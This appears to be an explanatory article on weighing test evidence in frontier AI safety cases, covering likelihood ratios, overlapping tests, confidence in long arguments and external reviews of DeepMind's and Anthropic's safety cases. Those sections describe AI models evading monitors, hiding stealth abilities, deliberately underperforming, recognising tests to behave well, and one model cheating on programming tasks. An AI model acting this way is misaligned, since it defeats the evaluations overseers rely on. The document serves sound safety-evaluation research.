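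Most pairs of tests partly overlap. Suppose a developer follows the broad test with a similar benchmark that, on its own, also passes 95% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones. Because the prompts are alike, 98% of the safe systems that passed the first benchmark also pass the second, and so do 80% of the unsafe ones. The second pass has a conditional ratio of only 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. Even the undiscriminating attack, whose failure has a ratio of 1.5, would add more if it were independent of the broad test.

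A second pass can also raise confidence more than it would if the two tests were independent. In the earlier example, three-quarters of unsafe systems give in to persistence and the rest are harmful in languages other than English. Of 1,000 unsafe systems, 400 pass the broad test: 375 with the persistence fault and 25 with the language fault. The strict test catches all 375 and, if its results are independent of the broad test's for systems with the same fault, about 22 of the 25. Only 3 of the 400 pass the strict test, compared with 30% of safe systems, so the conditional ratio is 40.

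| Second test, after a pass on the broad test | Ratio on its own | Conditional ratio | Posterior (prior 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat of the broad test | 2.375 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Similar benchmark | 2.375 | 1.2 | 0.74 |
| Undiscriminating attack, independent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| Strict test, independent | 10 | 10 | 0.96 |
| Strict test, with the two faults | 10 | 40 | 0.99 |

With the two faults, the ratio for passing both tests is 95 in either order, but each test's contribution depends on which came first. The broad test contributes a factor of 2.375 if it comes first and 9.5 if it comes second, because the faulty systems that pass the strict test all have the fault that the broad test is good at catching. A developer therefore can't rank a set of tests once and work down the list, because the order of the remaining tests may change after each result.

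### Why varied evidence usually counts for more

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, use a measure from Assurance 2.0 that makes the value of variety explicit. If C is the claim, E₁ the first result and E₂ the second, then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second result multiplies confidence in the claim. The right side is largest when the second result is unlikely given only the first, but likely if the claim is also true. After the system passes the broad test, a reviewer thinks it has a 93% chance of passing the similar benchmark, or 98% if it is safe. Passing would therefore multiply her confidence that it is safe by only 1.06. She thinks it has a 22% chance of passing the strict test, or 30% if it is safe, so passing that test would multiply her confidence by 1.36.

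In a hypothetical safety case about cyber misuse, Barrett and colleagues consider a developer who claims to detect every new kind of attack within a day. The developer could monitor dark-web chat groups and receive reports that companies' security teams share with one another. The second source adds the most if it picks up attacks that the first misses. Experts would have to judge how often that happens, and the paper gives no formula for it.

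Two tests with different prompts are still not varied if they can fail for the same reason. For example, the same automated judge may score both, or unsafe systems may recognise both as tests. The limit of 1/r on the likelihood ratio then applies to the pair as a whole.

### Exceptions to the variety-of-evidence thesis

According to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* that this is not always true.

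In their model, an instrument reports whether some prediction of the hypothesis holds. A reliable instrument always reports correctly, while an unreliable one gives positive reports at random. In one example, the prediction holds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 20% of the time. If the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5, two positive reports raise it to 0.80 if they come from one instrument, but only 0.77 if they come from two.

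The single instrument does better because an unreliable one would seldom give two positive reports in a row. The agreement raises the probability that the instrument is reliable from 0.20 to 0.76, which makes both reports more credible. One instrument beats two whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) exceeds one half, where r is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive report.

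This exception probably matters little for safety tests. A faulty scoring rule often misses harmful replies, so it passes nearly every system, and a is close to 1. Two instruments always do better than one in this comparison when a is above one half.

Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected that an unreliable source is often biased rather than random. If a biased source always gives the same answer, we learn nothing from hearing it again. When unreliable sources are modelled this way, two fully independent sources always give more support than a single one, although a partial increase in independence can still weaken the support.

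*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, a later paper by Claveau and Grenier, describes a more troubling exception, in which one source reports on two different predictions of a hypothesis. The source is 75% likely to be reliable, and each prediction is true only a third of the time even if the hypothesis is true. The first positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. The second lowers it to 0.67, because the two predictions are rarely both true, so a source that always gives positive reports becomes the more likely explanation.

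The strict test could have the same problem, since safe systems rarely pass it. Suppose a developer runs two different tests, each with the strict test's pass rates and otherwise independent, and one automated judge scores both. There is a 10% chance that the judge is broken and passes everything. The first pass raises the probability that the system is safe from 0.50 to 0.74, but the second lowers it to 0.64. The probability that the judge is broken rises to 40% after the first pass and 71% after the second. If each test had its own judge, with the same chance of being broken, two passes would raise the probability of safety to 0.89. The developer could also try the judge on replies known to be harmful, which would remove most of the doubt about the judge with little effort.

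It is hard to say how common such exceptions are. Claveau and Grenier searched the possible settings of their model and found that a slight increase in the variety of predictions failed to strengthen the support in about 28% of them. They concluded that the thesis survives as a rule of thumb, since it is right about three times as often as it is wrong. They acknowledge that these figures would describe practice only if every setting were equally common. Osimani and Landes (2023) used a different model of unreliable sources in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*. They found considerably fewer exceptions and concluded that the thesis holds in most realistic cases. A developer who chooses varied tests will usually be right, but when passes are rare, they should check whether the tests share a judge.

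### Overlapping prompts within one benchmark

Prompts written from one template overlap in the same way as whole tests, since a model that refuses one will probably refuse its siblings. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. With 10 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. With 25 prompts per template and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, and the effective sample size falls to about 153.

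Using an effective sample of 274 prompts instead of 520 lowers the likelihood ratio of a clean result from 13.7 to about 4 when the harm rates compared are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. Kaur warns that putting the effective sample into the formula gives only a rough answer, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies from template to template. With the same average rates and correlation, that model gives a ratio of about 6.2. The rough method overcorrects here, but both methods reduce the ratio by more than half.

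Writing more prompts from the same templates helps less and less. With 52 templates and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample cannot exceed 520, however many prompts are written. New templates count in full toward the effective sample. The formula works less well when whole tasks overlap, because there are too few tasks to estimate the correlation. In one of Google DeepMind's suites, for example, nine of eleven tasks were alike.

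Several replies to one prompt also provide overlapping evidence. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a reply judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This is compatible with a harm rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%. The testers sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies, so readers can't work out the rate per reply, which is the rate users would experience. Treating the 1,640 replies as independent would also be wrong. One of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its samples, so replies to the same prompt were clearly related.

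### The place of a claim in the argument

In a safety case, a test often supports a narrow claim, and the safety of the system depends on several such claims together. Suppose a system is safe only if the model refuses dangerous requests and the developer's monitoring catches misuse. A reviewer holds the refusal claim at 0.95 and the monitoring claim at 0.60. If the claims are independent, her confidence in both is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. She can run one more test, on either claim:

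| | Likelihood ratio | Refusal claim | Monitoring claim | Both claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| After a pass on a refusal test | 5.2 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| After a pass on a monitoring test | 2.7 | 0.95 | 0.80 | **0.76** |

The refusal test gives stronger evidence for its own claim but adds almost nothing to confidence in the system. Overall confidence would stay at 0.60 even if we could prove that the model always refuses. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and recommend aiming for about the same high level in every claim.

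If a system is safe only when several independent claims are all true, a result that supports one claim multiplies overall confidence by that claim's posterior probability divided by its prior. This ratio is 1.04 for the refusal test and 1.33 for the monitoring test. The log-ratio therefore ranks the tests correctly here, although it did poorly as a general measure of support.

The ranking changes if either claim would be enough on its own, as when two safeguards back each other up. Confidence in the system then starts at 1 − (0.05 × 0.40) = 0.98. The refusal test removes 80% of the doubt about its claim, which raises confidence in the system to 0.996. The monitoring test removes 50% of the doubt about its claim, which raises confidence only to 0.99. The better test in this case is the one whose result removes the larger share of the remaining doubt, which is the measure Z. A reviewer therefore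 needs to know whether both claims must hold or one is enough before ranking the tests.

In an example from Barrett and colleagues' cyber misuse case, the developer claims that it would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. To do this, it must detect the attack, revise the safety case and shut the system down. The argument also depends on four connecting assumptions, such as that the tests resemble real conditions. Barrett and colleagues assigned each of these seven components an invented probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and the probabilities multiply to 0.17.

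They then considered two doubts. Past attacks had gone unnoticed for weeks, and executives under pressure might refuse to shut the system down. On their figures, answering the first would raise overall confidence to 0.25, while answering the second would raise it only to 0.20.

### Why long arguments end with low confidence

The 0.17 is low partly because the individual probabilities were modest, but multiplying high probabilities also lowers the total. If ten independent claims each have a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For the seven components to give 0.95 overall, each would need a probability of about 0.993, and they made up only a fragment of a full safety case.

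Multiplication is correct only if the claims are independent. If ten claims at 0.95 were either all true or all false, overall confidence would be 0.95. If no two of them could be false at once, it would be 0.50, because the ten doubts of 0.05 would add up. Adding the doubts gives the lowest confidence consistent with the individual figures. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of this "sum of doubts" method, but the bound holds however the claims are related. Real claims often depend on the same budget, team or research, so the correct figure usually lies between these extremes, and a reviewer may not know where.

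Critics object that this makes numerical confidence useless for long arguments. A thorough developer who spells out 20 assumptions will get a lower figure than a careless one who mentions five, even if their systems are equally safe. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway studied 12 proposals for calculating confidence in such arguments. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the pair showed that every method could give implausible results after small changes to the proposers' own examples. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

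The objection is right about comparisons between arguments of different lengths, but confidence should shrink when a system's safety depends on more uncertain claims. If it depends on ten independent claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, the system has a 40% chance of being unsafe. Leaving five of those claims out of the document would lower the calculated risk without changing the system. But splitting a claim into parts shouldn't lower confidence in it. If a reviewer gives a claim a probability of 0.60 and splits it into two independent, equally likely parts, each part should get about 0.77 so that the product is still 0.60. The mistake is to give every part 0.95 by default without checking that the product makes sense.

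Bloomfield and Rushby propose letting an analyst raise the calculated confidence by hand when an argument proceeds by small, well-justified steps. This removes the penalty for thoroughness, but Barrett and colleagues note that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce. A developer could also use them to reach whatever figure it wanted.

Another option is to find a second, different line of evidence for a weak claim. This addresses the cause of the low figure, and the conditional likelihood ratio measures how much the extra evidence adds.

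More elaborate methods can model how the claims are related. A Bayesian network records how the probability of each claim depends on others, so it can represent shared causes and alternative arguments for the same conclusion. Dempster–Shafer theory also distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence for it. Both need more information than multiplying probabilities does, and Bloomfield and Rushby think experts can rarely supply all the conditional probabilities a network requires.

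Instead of estimating a probability, some engineers list the reasons for doubting an argument and count how many they have resolved. A score of "8|10" means they have resolved eight of ten doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) calls this a Baconian probability and notes that it doesn't define how much each resolved doubt adds to confidence. Because the count treats trivial and fatal doubts alike, it can't show which test to run next.

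The most defensible reply is to keep the arithmetic but use it only for comparisons. For their "what if" exercises, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest deliberately exaggerated inputs, such as 95% for high confidence and 5% for low, to find which claims affect the total most. The ranking can be reliable even when the total is not. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example can't say whether her confidence in the monitoring claim is 0.50 or 0.70. Her confidence in the whole system could then be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.67, too wide a range to support a release decision. But passing the monitoring test would multiply that confidence by between 1.23 and 1.45, and passing the refusal test would multiply it by only 1.04, so she can still tell that the monitoring test would add more.

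## What did reviewers find when they ranked the tests in a real safety case?

Without measured pass rates, reviewers have to rank tests by judgement. Six outside reviewers did this for the safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They relied mainly on published documents, although DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft.

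### The argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025. They argued that a misaligned AI would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth that matches the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness. A model with situational awareness knows facts about itself and the setting it runs in, looks for more of them, and can use them to pursue an aim. They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven tests of situational awareness.

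If severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, showing that the model lacks either one is enough. A reviewer who is 80% confident that it lacks stealth, and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness, would be 96% confident that it lacks at least one, provided that her doubts are independent. But a model that deliberately underperformed would make both sets of results misleading. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has both abilities and hid them throughout, her confidence that it lacks each one could still be 80%, but her confidence that it lacks at least one would fall to 89%. DeepMind acknowledged that a model might deliberately underperform, but the reviewers objected that DeepMind gave no argument for ruling this out.

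### Five grades instead of numbers

Two of the reviewers weighed the test results for each claim by considering whether the tests measured the right ability, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and how far the results would carry over to deployment. They then chose one of five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. Like a likelihood ratio, the grades describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability that the claim is true.

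| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

The evidence that the model performed poorly had problems too. DeepMind compared the model with people on the stealth tests, but it had few human results and they varied a lot. DeepMind also described its thresholds as somewhat arbitrary.

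The reviewers reported no numbers because they thought any probabilities would be highly subjective and because the test results overlapped. They added that more exact arithmetic would not settle the main disagreements, which were about what the tests measured and whether the results would transfer.

This is a good reason not to report a single figure, but a reviewer could still report a range, because the disagreement about transfer is a disagreement about a probability. Suppose 90% of models without top-level stealth would do poorly on DeepMind's stealth tests. The likelihood ratio then depends on what share of models that could be stealthy in deployment would also do poorly, perhaps because the tasks are unlike real work. If that share is 45%, the ratio is 2, and if it is 80%, the ratio is about 1.1. A reviewer who can't narrow the range would call the evidence weak either way, so the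 grade is nearly as informative as the numbers. But with the range, DeepMind could see which probability to dispute and which experiment would change the reviewer's mind.

### The five stealth tests

The reviewers got most of their evidence about stealth from two tests. One measured whether the model could cover its tracks. They valued it because it required several concealment skills in a single task, from spotting an opportunity to avoiding detection afterwards. The other measured whether the model could evade an active monitor. A model with robust stealth at the level of the best humans should have done much better on both tests than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

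This reasoning depends on how high the threshold is. A model that fails a task requiring four skills may still have three of them. Its failure is good evidence that it lacks top-level stealth, which should include all four, but weaker evidence that it lacks enough stealth to cause harm where oversight is lax. The reviewers listed several reasons less stealth might be enough. For instance, AI agents can act faster than people and may have more opportunities to cause harm.

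A third test measured long-term strategic rule-breaking. The reviewers gave it less weight because a model could also fail it through poor planning, too little exploration, mistakes in carrying out the task or poor risk management. A failure would be likely whether or not the model was capable of stealth, so it was weak evidence that the model lacked that ability.

The remaining tests, which covered patterns of oversight and influence over people's decisions, were poor evidence about stealth. The reviewers thought the results could equally reflect differences in persuasiveness or speed, weak oversight, or time pressure on the user. They denied that influencing decisions was specifically a stealth ability, but did not dismiss it as a danger. In DeepMind's results, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

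The reviewers were inconsistent about whether these two tests counted against DeepMind's claim. When weighing the evidence, they say the results were not much more likely if the model lacked stealth than under the rival explanations, which implies a likelihood ratio close to 1. Later in the review, they call the same tests weak evidence against the claim, which implies a ratio below 1. This matters when combining results, because omitting a test with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds on the claim, but omitting two tests with ratios of 0.8 each would overstate them by more than half.

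### Eleven awareness tests or three

Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests all measured whether a model would notice and remove a restriction in its environment that blocked its task. The other two each measured a different ability. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven tests as about three distinct ones.

The suite also left out much of what DeepMind meant by situational awareness. Most of the tests ran in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up through memory or repeated use. In deployment, a prompt or document might give the model the information it failed to find on its own. A model could also fail a test because it gave up too early or used its tools badly, even if it understood its situation.

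The reviewers counted the nine similar tests as one, for a total of three, which is probably a little too severe. If the results on those nine had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 1.8 independent tests after adjusting for the design effect, for a total of nearly four. There is some evidence that the nine are not interchangeable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, solved three of the eleven tests. At most two of those three were the unusual tests, so the model solved at least one of the nine similar ones and failed at least six. The nine may still measure one ability at different levels of difficulty. In that case, the failures add little new evidence, but the successes help show how far the ability has developed.

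### The premise behind the tests

DeepMind's argument also depends on the premise that a misaligned AI cannot cause severe harm without both abilities. The reviewers thought this premise was poorly supported. DeepMind cited expert consensus that some situational awareness is necessary, but the reviewers found that the cited work did not establish the minimum level. DeepMind argued that top-level stealth is necessary by analogy with employees, saying that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies and should do the same for AI.

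The reviewers answered by citing two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither required stealth, because in each case ordinary controls failed to stop one harmful change.

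CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The reviewers set that threshold themselves, at about $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, because DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm. Neither accident involved a deliberate saboteur, so they do not show how often one would succeed. But they show that a single change can get past ordinary oversight and cause enormous damage, which casts doubt on the claim that doing so requires exceptional skill at concealment.

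The premise is therefore a weak point in the argument. If a reviewer is only 60% confident in it, no result on the sixteen tests can raise her confidence in the whole argument above 60%, so better evidence about oversight may raise her confidence more than better tests would. The model might still be safe if the argument fails, but DeepMind would need a different argument to show it.

### The reviewers' verdict on their own method

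The two reviewers who weighed the evidence said that doing so forced them to examine the results from different angles, and they recommended trying it if time permits. But they also said that the outputs were "not directly useful". This criticism is credible because Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, helped create the framework they were using.

One probable reason is that no decision depended on the grades. DeepMind had not said how much confidence it needed, so nobody could tell whether "moderate" was enough. The grades were also coarse, with all six either moderate or weak, and the three lines of the table give a developer little idea what to do next.

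The ranking of individual tests was more useful than this verdict suggests. The reviewers used it later in the review to challenge how DeepMind had used the tests. They argued that only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support, and that the awareness suite was much narrower than its size implied. A developer could address both points by replacing the weak stealth tests and adding different kinds of awareness test.

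The formal method's contribution to this is harder to judge, because every member of the team had read the safety case and written down doubts before the structured work began, and many of the later findings were already on those lists. The grades also reflect the judgement of two people on a team that set out to show that the system was unsafe. That attitude helps reviewers find flaws, but it may lead them to grade favourable evidence too low. Another team could check this by grading the same results without seeing the first grades.

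The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards of a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one. Five months before the review appeared, DeepMind had used the same tests in its report on Gemini 3 Pro as an additional way to assess misalignment. It called the approach exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. If the original safety case was also meant as research, DeepMind had less reason to meet the standards of a finished one. The tests would still be equally weak evidence about deployment, because a result's likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how the developer meant to use it.

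In an August 2026 follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues put more emphasis on what people learn from a safety case. They imagined a company whose robots work alongside people and which wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They reused DeepMind's safety case and its review to analyse the risk that the agent would scheme. Under their proposal, the executive who decides must show that she understands the decision and the evidence well enough to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They found that working through these requirements changed the decision, the system and the safety case. However, this was a role-playing exercise by the people who proposed the method, and nobody took the tests of understanding they devised.

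Engineers in other industries also tend to prefer discussion to calculation. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 19 practitioners most often mentioned reviewing one another's safety cases, searching for doubts that could defeat a claim, and comparing the case with checklists. They also described obstacles to assessing confidence, including the extra work, a lack of guidance, subjective results, and distrust of the methods.

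The interviewers recruited practitioners through their own professional networks, so the sample may not be typical. Engineers' dislike of numerical methods also doesn't prove that these methods rank evidence badly. But Graydon and Holloway got implausible results from the published methods, which supports the engineers' distrust. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

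### Probabilities from language models

One objection to numerical estimates is that an outsider can't reproduce an expert's guess. In their 2025 study of cyber misuse, Barrett and colleagues tried to solve this by using language models in place of experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which participants make separate estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. Anyone can rerun the procedure, and the reasoning behind each estimate may also be easier to inspect than an expert's private judgement.

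Reproducing an estimate doesn't show that it is right. Language models learn from much of the same text, so several of them may make the same mistake, and a second run may repeat it. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If one in 20 of the forecaster's sunny forecasts has been wrong, we can be 95% confident in the next one. But developers have no long record of past safety cases to check their estimates against, least of all for catastrophes.

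The estimates would also have to be very precise. In the seven-part argument about cyber misuse, lowering each probability from 99.3% to 98% would cut overall confidence from 95% to 87%. Few people could tell whether a panel of human or AI experts had estimated such a probability to within one or two percentage points.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that putting numbers on confidence is difficult, but that the attempt can improve a safety case. The verdict on the DeepMind review was similar, but the two findings are not independent, because Stephen Barrett led both studies and they used the same framework.

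### The evidence that METR trusted

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments with much more access than DeepMind's reviewers had. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low.

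METR graded problems by how they affected this conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change it, a significant issue cast real doubt on a claim but didn't change the conclusion, and a critical issue was likely to change it. Unlike the grades in the DeepMind review, this system makes it easier to see which weaknesses matter for the decision. It also depends on the developer explaining how the evidence fits together. METR complained that Anthropic had not made clear which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they turned out differently.

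In 2025, METR relied mostly on the limited abilities of Opus 4 and on experience with earlier models. It had itself measured how long a software task Anthropic's models could complete, and it accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable on long and complex work. A model that can't carry out a complicated plan is unlikely to succeed at sabotage, whatever its aims. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4's abilities were limited because users could easily trick it into breaking its rules. METR gave that argument almost no weight, since a highly capable model might be just as easy to trick.

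METR had less trust in tests of the model's aims. It thought that Opus 4 might recognise a test without any visible reasoning, and behave well for that reason. Anthropic had also run trials with planted faults, including the audit by Marks and colleagues. The fault in those trials was broad, common, surprising and easy to trigger, so METR was not impressed that auditors had caught it. The trials provided little evidence that auditors would catch a rare or subtle fault.

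By the following spring, the argument from limited ability was weaker. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it found very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic's main evidence was a staff survey, in which none of 16 people believed the company could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

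Five of the 16 had originally answered differently. Three had said it was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. If Anthropic questioned only those five, the process could also correct only overestimates, since nobody would have asked the other 11 whether they had underestimated the model. METR recommended more rigorous tests, which it thought were still feasible.

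METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use has an advantage over an artificial test because the tasks are real, but the strength of the evidence depends on the fault. Suppose a safe model would cause no incident in that time. If an unsafe model would cause a noticeable incident with probability 0.9, a few weeks without one have a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of safety. If the unsafe model would act only on a rare opportunity, and the probability of an incident is therefore only 0.1, the ratio is 1.1. A developer can't use this evidence to decide on the first release, since it becomes available only afterwards.

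Anthropic's tests for dangerous aims again received less trust. They relied on artificial scenarios, and METR thought the results would not be very informative until Anthropic investigated how often the model recognised them as artificial and how this changed its behaviour. METR also knew of some misbehaviour, none of it severe, that the tests had missed. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs on one set of long programming tasks. Such misses give informal evidence about a test's hit rate on faults that nobody planted. METR was therefore "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment.

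Anthropic had not stated what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. Without such a limit, a developer can treat each incident as too minor to matter, and a reviewer can't estimate how likely a clean assessment would be if the claim were false.

METR changed its view of several results after getting access to private information. In one test, Opus 4.6 had scored much higher than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR that the experiment had flaws and that the true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

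METR could also uncover new facts by asking questions. In 2025 Anthropic initially said that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its real motives out of its reasoning, so the absence of bad motives in the reasoning becomes weaker evidence that the model has none. DeepMind's reviewers had little opportunity to ask questions like this.

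As a condition of access, Anthropic reviewed both of METR's documents before publication and had a general right to veto the 2026 one. METR says it rephrased one minor issue to protect confidential information and that nothing important to its main conclusions was removed. It wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

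## Which tests should a developer run when the rankings differ?

METR weighed results that already existed, but a developer planning tests has to choose before seeing any results. The value of a test that nobody has run yet is the average of what each possible result would be worth, weighted by how likely that result is.

### Expected information gain

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, based such an average on Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, called entropy. If a claim has probability p, the uncertainty about it in bits is

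H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and zero when the claim is certainly true or certainly false. The expected information gain of a test is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it:

expected information gain = H(p) − [eH(q) + (1 − e)H(f)]

As before, e is the share of all systems that pass, q is the posterior after a pass and f is the posterior after a fail. With a prior of 0.5, the calculation goes as follows:

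| Result | Chance of the result | Posterior | Uncertainty left (bits) | Uncertainty removed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, broad test | 67.5% | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Fail, broad test | 32.5% | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Pass, strict test | 16.5% | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Fail, strict test | 83.5% | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The broad test averages 0.28 bits and the strict one 0.11, even though the strict test ranks higher once a system has passed. Systems usually fail the strict test, and the developer learns almost nothing from a fail. Most of the broad test's value comes from its fails, which are fairly common and leave little doubt that the system is unsafe.

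Bits of uncertainty removed are different from bits of evidence. A pass on the strict test provides 3.32 bits of evidence but removes only 0.56 bits of uncertainty, and no test can remove more than the 1 bit present at the start. A single result can also add uncertainty. If a developer is 90% confident that a system is safe and it fails the broad test, confidence drops to 43%, which is close to 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. On average over both results, though, a test never adds uncertainty.

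### Other averages

Psychologists who study how people choose questions have used several other averages. *Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) compares the main ones. Probability gain is the expected increase in the chance of guessing correctly whether the claim is true. Impact is the average size of the change in confidence, up or down. Diagnosticity is the average likelihood ratio after inverting any ratio below 1, so that strong evidence in either direction gives a large number.

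| Average at a prior of 0.5 | Broad test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain (bits) | **0.28** | 0.11 |
| Probability gain | **0.275** | 0.135 |
| Impact | **0.275** | 0.135 |
| Diagnosticity | **5.5** | 2.8 |

Impact equals 2p(1 − p)(s − u), where p is the prior probability that the system is safe, and s and u are the pass rates of safe and unsafe systems. For a given prior, impact therefore ranks these tests in the same order as Nozick's measure, s − u, which is why that measure is more useful for choosing a test than for scoring a result.

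The broad test leads on all four averages here, but the averages don't always give the same ranking. For a sceptic whose prior is 0.2, the broad test has a higher information gain than the strict test, 0.17 bits against 0.08, but its probability gain is zero because the sceptic would still guess that the system is unsafe after a pass. The strict test has a probability gain of 0.036, because a pass on it would change the guess. When Nelson generated questions at random, the averages gave different rankings in 7% of trials with two questions and in more than 99% of trials with 15.

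Diagnosticity has a serious flaw. A conclusive result has an infinite likelihood ratio, so a question with any chance of producing one counts as infinitely useful. Nelson recorded the features of about 500 people walking across a university campus. None of the men wore a skirt, so "is this person wearing a skirt?" has infinite diagnosticity as a question for finding out someone's sex. Yet it would give the right answer only 52% of the time, compared with 93% for asking about hair length. Likewise, if safe systems never attack the testers' computers and one unsafe system in a million does, a test only for such attacks has infinite diagnosticity, although practically every unsafe system would pass it.

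Nelson also asked students to rank four questions about imaginary creatures by how useful they were. Of 148 usable rankings, 32% matched information gain exactly, 27% matched probability gain and impact (which agreed in this case), and none matched diagnosticity. *Experience matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010) later found that probability gain best explained people's choices when they had learned the probabilities from experience. People chose differently when they were given the probabilities in words, which is closer to what a reviewer gets from a test report.

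These experiments show which questions people find useful when mistakes in either direction are equally bad. Nelson and colleagues say that when some mistakes are worse than others, or some questions take more resources to ask, people should take those differences into account instead of using a general measure of information. Lindley likewise applied his measure to experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. But for a developer deciding whether to release a system, deploying an unsafe one is usually much worse than holding back a safe one.

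### The value of a test for a decision

Suppose that needlessly holding back a safe system costs 1 unit, and deploying an unsafe one costs K units, so that K is the loss ratio. If the probability of safety is q, deploying has an expected cost of (1 − q)K and holding back has an expected cost of q. Deploying is the better choice when q/(1 − q), the odds that the system is safe, is at least K. The posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so a result justifies deployment when

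likelihood ratio ≥ K/prior odds

A developer who starts from even odds needs a likelihood ratio at least as large as the loss ratio, K. If K is 20, a developer who starts at 0.8 needs a likelihood ratio of 5, while a sceptic who starts at 0.2 needs 80. Kaur derives the same rule and applies it to a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay. She compares an unsafe harm rate with half that rate, and finds that the regulator would need 915 clean prompts if the unsafe rate is 1 in 100 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

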